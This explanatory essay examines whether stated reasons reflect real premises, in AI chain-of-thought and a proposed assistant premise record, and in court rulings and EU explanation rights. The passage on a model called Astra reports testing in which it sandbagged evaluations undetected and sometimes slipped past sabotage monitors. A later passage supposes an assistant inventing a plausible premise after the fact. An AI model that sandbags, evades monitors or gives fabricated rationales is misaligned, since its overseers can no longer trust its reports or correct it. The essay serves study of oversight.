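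Even when a model needs its written steps to reach a decision, those steps may leave out an important premise. A model might have to calculate an applicant's debts as a share of her income before it can decide on her loan. It writes out the calculation correctly and refuses the loan because the result is above 30 per cent. If it would have allowed up to 40 per cent for someone with a different surname, the calculation did affect the decision, but the explanation omits the premise she would most want to know, that the limit depends on the applicant's surname.

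Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors.

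OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and therefore suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning. This fits METR's position, since a model that needs written steps to do harm has to put them somewhere a monitor can read. But according to OpenAI's more detailed report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths". Longer texts don't seem to have prevented the decline, although a long text may contain little that the model needed.

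Most of these findings come from tests in which Astra was told to avoid detection. They are evidence of what it can conceal, but they don't measure how often it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee models, according to Gizmodo. Developers might try to make this reasoning more faithful by rewarding a model when its reasoning looks faithful. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that many researchers consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on their chains of thought, because this could encourage the models to deceive. They hope that training models to report on their decisions separately could make the reasoning more faithful without that risk.

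### A record of premises

In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain (2026) proposes that an AI assistant should keep an explicit record of premises, and that people should trust this record more than a fluent explanation. Each premise has its own entry, marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected, with links to the evidence for it and the actions that depend on it. Software outside the model allows an important action only if every premise the action depends on is committed, or if the human expert overrides this requirement and the software logs the risk.

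Jain gives the example of a physics teacher who uses an assistant to set exercises on Newton's third law. She wants at least 80 per cent on routine drills, and her student scores 85 per cent. She is about to move him on to harder material, but in class he can't explain why the forces are equal and opposite, or apply the idea to swimming.

Under the proposal, the assistant shows the teacher the premise her plan depends on, "drill score implies transfer", and marks it as contested, instead of just writing more drills. It then suggests a test that could settle whether the premise holds: the student teaches the idea back to her and tries an unfamiliar problem. In the test, he follows the procedure but can't justify it, so she works on explanation before moving him on.

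Jain sorts the entries into goals, beliefs about causes, and rules for evidence and commitment. The goals are close to Simon's value premises and the beliefs to his factual ones. The rules describe part of the procedure. Here software carries them out, whereas Carroll's Tortoise could have kept accepting such rules without ever acting on them.

The proposal includes predictions but no experiment. Jain expects people who use such records to reach equally good decisions faster, to accept fewer bad recommendations, and to spend less time reopening questions they have settled.

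Whether the record would be faithful depends on whose decision it is supposed to explain. It would explain why the software allowed or blocked an action, much as MYCIN's record explained its advice, because the software checks the status of each premise before it acts. It might not explain why the model made a recommendation. The model could recommend moving the student on because the teacher seemed impatient, then propose a plausible premise about drill scores for the record. If the teacher believes that premise and acts on it, it is operative in her decision even though it played no part in the model's.

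The software also can't block an action over a premise that nobody has entered. The model's tendency to agree with an impatient teacher would not appear in the record, so she would have no entry to contest.

A researcher could test for both problems by adapting the hint experiments. She could change the entry to say that drill scores do not imply transfer, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the assistant still recommends moving the student on. If it does, the entry probably wasn't operative. She could then restore the entry and add a remark by the teacher about being keen to get to the next topic. If the assistant now changes its recommendation but records the same premises, the record has left out the teacher's impatience.

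## What courts accept as the reasons for a decision

Public bodies often have to give reasons for their decisions, and judges have had to settle whether those reasons are what the officials had in mind, what they wrote down, or anything that would support the result. American courts mostly go by what the officials wrote down. A government agency's written decision may leave out an official's impatience, just as the assistant's record left out the teacher's, and if someone challenges the decision in court, the judges will usually not look for it.

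### Reasons that come too late

In the late 1930s, the managers of the Federal Water Service Corporation, which owned water, gas and electricity companies, wanted to reorganise it. They needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share trading. While the Commission was considering their plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, these would have become shares in a new company, and the new shares would have had a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission approved the plan only after an amendment required the managers to give up the shares for what they had paid, plus 4 per cent interest.

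The Securities and Exchange Commission accepted that a company's managers had bought its shares honestly, openly and at a fair price. But it reasoned that managers are like trustees, and that courts had long forbidden trustees to trade in the property they look after. The managers sued, and in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Commission had misread the law, because courts did not forbid managers to buy their company's shares just because they were managers.

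The Commission's lawyers also defended the order by arguing that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, and that the Commission knew from long experience why this called for a strict rule. The Court agreed that Congress had given the Commission power to act on such grounds. But the Commission had not said it was doing so, and the Court would judge the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

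Suppose the permit clerk refuses an application because it arrived on 4 March, and the applicant proves that it arrived on 28 February. The city's lawyer argues that the street already had too many stalls, which is also a permitted ground for refusal. Under the rule in *Chenery*, the judge can't uphold the refusal on that ground, because the clerk didn't rely on it. The permit office is responsible for deciding how many stalls are too many, and it hasn't decided yet. The judge sends the application back, and the office may refuse it again because of the crowding.

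Courts are less strict with each other than with agencies. If a lower court reaches the right result for the wrong reason, a higher court will normally uphold the result, since it can supply the correct legal ground itself. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a law review article, points out that courts also uphold Acts of Congress on grounds that Congress never stated. It argues that the stricter rule for agencies comes from more than distrust of their lawyers.

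Hugo Black, writing for the three dissenting justices in *Chenery*, found the Commission's reasons clear enough and doubted that more words could make them clearer. He also thought the Commission had drawn on its experience, even though its opinion mostly cited court cases. If he was right, the Court disregarded an operative premise because the commissioners had not stated it.

Later events partly support Black. According to *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, a 1946 opinion by the appeal court, the Commission heard no new evidence and reaffirmed its order in February 1945. The appeal court set the order aside again, but in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in an opinion by Frank Murphy, who had dissented with Black. The managers still lost their profit, although the Commission had explained its order better the second time.

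### Questions an official need not answer

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) made it very difficult to question officials under oath about their stated reasons for a decision. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum rates that market agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. When the agencies challenged his order, the trial court let their lawyers question him at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The lawyers emphasized that he had disregarded a memorandum by one of his officials that favoured the agencies.

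Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that the Secretary should never have had to answer these questions. He thought that putting them to a judge would be "destructive of judicial responsibility", and that the Secretary, who had been doing similar work, deserved the same protection.

It was unclear what the Secretary had considered. He had first lowered the rates in 1933, and in 1939 he had to decide what rates would have been reasonable between 1933 and 1937. The agencies gave him evidence that business had changed. For example, more animals were arriving by lorry in small consignments, which cost more per head to handle. He nevertheless set the rates at their 1933 level.

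Justice Owen Roberts, in dissent, noted that an examiner's report in the new proceedings had kept nearly all the old cost findings, down to the fourth decimal place. He thought it plain that the Secretary had not considered the changes. The majority replied that the Secretary had weighed them and found they did not justify higher rates. The Secretary would have set the same rates whether he ignored the new evidence or weighed it and found it unimportant. Questioning him might have helped to settle which he had done, though he might have misremembered or lied.

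### Why courts look at the record

*Chenery* bars reasons that lawyers add after an agency's decision, and *Morgan* bars most testimony about what officials were thinking when they made it. Courts therefore look for the agency's reasons in the written record, which contains the reasons officials gave at the time and the evidence they had in front of them.

It makes some sense for courts to accept an organisation's stated reasons as the reasons for its decision. Five commissioners may vote for the same order for five different reasons, and their staff may have written most of it. The text they approved is the one account they have all adopted. A judge can also check whether that account fits the evidence and the law without deciding whether a cabinet member is lying.

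The two rules stop an agency from inventing a reason after somebody has sued, but an official can still invent one while writing the decision, like the secretary who adds a cost target to the minutes. A court can find that an agency had a good reason and wrote it down, without finding that the agency acted for that reason.

### The census question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. The Census Bureau predicted that the question would reduce the response rate among households with noncitizens by 5.1 per cent. Ross's stated reason was that the Department of Justice had asked for better citizenship data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, the 1965 law against racial discrimination in voting. Several states, cities and other groups sued.

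In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the evidence Ross had supported his decision. He had weighed the value of the data against the risk of a lower response, and the choice was his to make. A different group of five rejected his explanation for the decision because it "seems to have been contrived". Only Chief Justice John Roberts was in both majorities, according to Willamette Law Online's summary of the case.

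The second majority compared Ross's account with internal documents and testimony. The table sets out the main mismatches.

| What one would expect if the request led to the decision | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Ross takes up the question after the request arrives | He began work on it about a week after taking office in 2017, and the request came that December |
| Voting rights come up early | The record contains no hint that he had them in mind when he began |
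| His staff know what the data are for | His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, and saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale" |
| The Department of Justice acts on its own initiative | Commerce officials first tried the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office, and Ross later contacted the Attorney General himself |
| The Department of Justice wants the best data it can get | It turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting them |

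Judges rarely see this much of an agency's internal work. Soon after the case began, Ross filed a second memo saying he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Department of Justice would request it. This led to the release of more than 12,000 further pages. Courts may examine officials' thinking after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", and the majority held that these pages largely justified doing so. Ross never testified, because the Supreme Court had blocked his deposition. The justices used what he and his staff had written and done to infer what had not motivated him.

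The majority saw nothing wrong with Ross wanting the question from the start. It accepted that officials arrive with preferences, look for support and often have political reasons they don't state. A court may not reject a stated reason just because the official also had unstated ones. But here the majority thought the only stated reason did not explain the decision.

### What the dissenters objected

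Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that the Court had never struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the agency's sincerity. In his view, an explanation is a pretext only if the stated reason played no part in the decision. He thought the evidence suggested at most that Ross also had other reasons. A senior Justice Department lawyer had drafted the request, and five others had reviewed it. After hearing from the Census Bureau, Ross had also changed his plan by combining the question with existing government records. Thomas thought courts should give an official the benefit of the doubt when the evidence fits an honest explanation as well as a dishonest one. He warned that opponents of almost any policy could now allege pretext.

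Justice Samuel Alito went further, saying that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons" (WRAL, *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*).

Ross's change of plan is weak evidence for Thomas's view, since it shows that Ross listened to advice about how to collect the data, not that he wanted the data for voting rights cases. Thomas has a better point about timing. Suppose a man decides in January to buy a motorbike and learns in March that it would halve his journey to work. By the time he pays for it in April, the shorter journey may be part of his reason. To find out, we would have to ask whether he would have bought the motorbike without that benefit.

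After two other offices had failed to ask for the data, Ross's policy director had staff look into whether Ross could add the question without any request. So the project does not seem to have depended on voting rights. This supports the majority's conclusion that the request could not adequately explain the decision, though it doesn't quite prove that voting rights had no influence on Ross by March 2018.

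The majority also did not determine why Ross wanted the question. The trial judge had concluded only that Ross acted for unknown reasons unrelated to the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court sent the matter back so that the department could explain its decision again, but did not rule that the question itself was unlawful. The government soon dropped the question.

Justice Stephen Breyer and three colleagues would have rejected Ross's decision even if his reason had been sincere. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*, Breyer thought the evidence suggested that asking the question would make citizenship data less accurate. The Court could have ruled on that ground without examining Ross's motives, but only by overruling his judgement about the evidence, which the other five justices were unwilling to do.

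### What a refused customer must be told

A woman in Austria, whom the court papers call CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit rating business, had found her not creditworthy. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. The score it sent her indicated very good credit.

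The rating business had not itself refused her the contract. But *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another business "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be short and clear enough for her to understand which of her data the company used and how. The company can't avoid this requirement by saying its system is complicated.

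Suppose the company rates CK's age at 60, her address at 15 and the time she has lived there at 45, each out of 100. She needs an average of 50 to pass, and hers is 40. The company could truthfully tell her that the three facts had equal weight, but she wouldn't learn from this that her address was the main problem.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose its mathematical formula, along with CK's data and the value it gave to each item. The EU judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own. The right exists so that people can give their view of a decision and contest it. A formula with 200 terms might show CK completely and accurately how the company calculated her score but still leave her unable to find anything to dispute.

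The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In the example, she would learn that she would have passed if the company had rated her address at 45. She could then reply that the company had used an old address, or that where she lives is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills.

The judgment also dealt with the very good score the company had sent her. If the Vienna court finds that the actual assessment was different, the company has to explain the difference. The word "actually" means that the company has to give the premises its system used, not just ones that sound reasonable. American courts ask less of officials, who usually only have to give defensible reasons.

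CK still needs a way to tell whether the explanation is true. The expert had proposed giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check whether the company had used the same calculation. The EU judges did not give her a right to such a list. Instead, a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

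### When a person uses the machine's answer

A bank's loan officer might read an applicant's credit score, interview her and then decide. If the officer does more than follow the score, the decision may not count as automated under the GDPR. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, could then apply. Its main paragraph, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets a person ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

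The right covers only systems listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, such as those that assess creditworthiness or sort job applications. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supplies, are on the list but exempt from Article 86. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

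The Act originally applied the article from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the article in a separate chapter, among the remedies, so the delay may not apply to it directly. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so an applicant can't safely rely on the original date.

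An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because the GDPR already gives a similar right. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, expects more of Article 86 in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) and wants the explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively.

The bank may also find it hard to say what role the score played. It would have to rely partly on the loan officer's account, and she may misjudge how much weight she gave the score, as the stockbrokers did with their financial information.

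### What written reasons secure

A person can contest a stated premise whether or not it was operative. If the permit office says that an application was late, the applicant can produce a postmark showing that it was on time. Under the rule in *Chenery*, the office can't switch to another reason in court, so disproving the stated one defeats the refusal, at least until the office makes a new decision. The applicant may care more about defeating the refusal than about what the clerk was really thinking.

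Published reasons can also make decisions more consistent. Black wrote in *Chenery* that a ruling in a single case is "a general advertisement to the trade". Other managers could read why the Commission had refused the managers in that case their profit, and avoid buying shares during a reorganisation. If the Commission later let somebody else keep such shares, those other managers could cite its earlier opinion against it. This works only if the reasons are specific, because an agency that refuses a request "in view of all the circumstances" commits itself to very little.

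Consistent reasons may also hide inconsistent decisions. Suppose the clerk accepts late forms from her friends and refuses everyone else's. Her refusal letters are consistent, since they all correctly cite the deadline. Nobody would discover the favouritism without looking at the permits she granted, and she may not have had to give reasons for those.

It usually remains unclear whether a stated premise actually led to the decision. The census case is an exception, but a careful official could learn from it how to avoid being caught. He could choose an acceptable reason before he starts, mention it in his first email and ask the other department for its request early. The documents would then match his explanation, whether or not he believed it.
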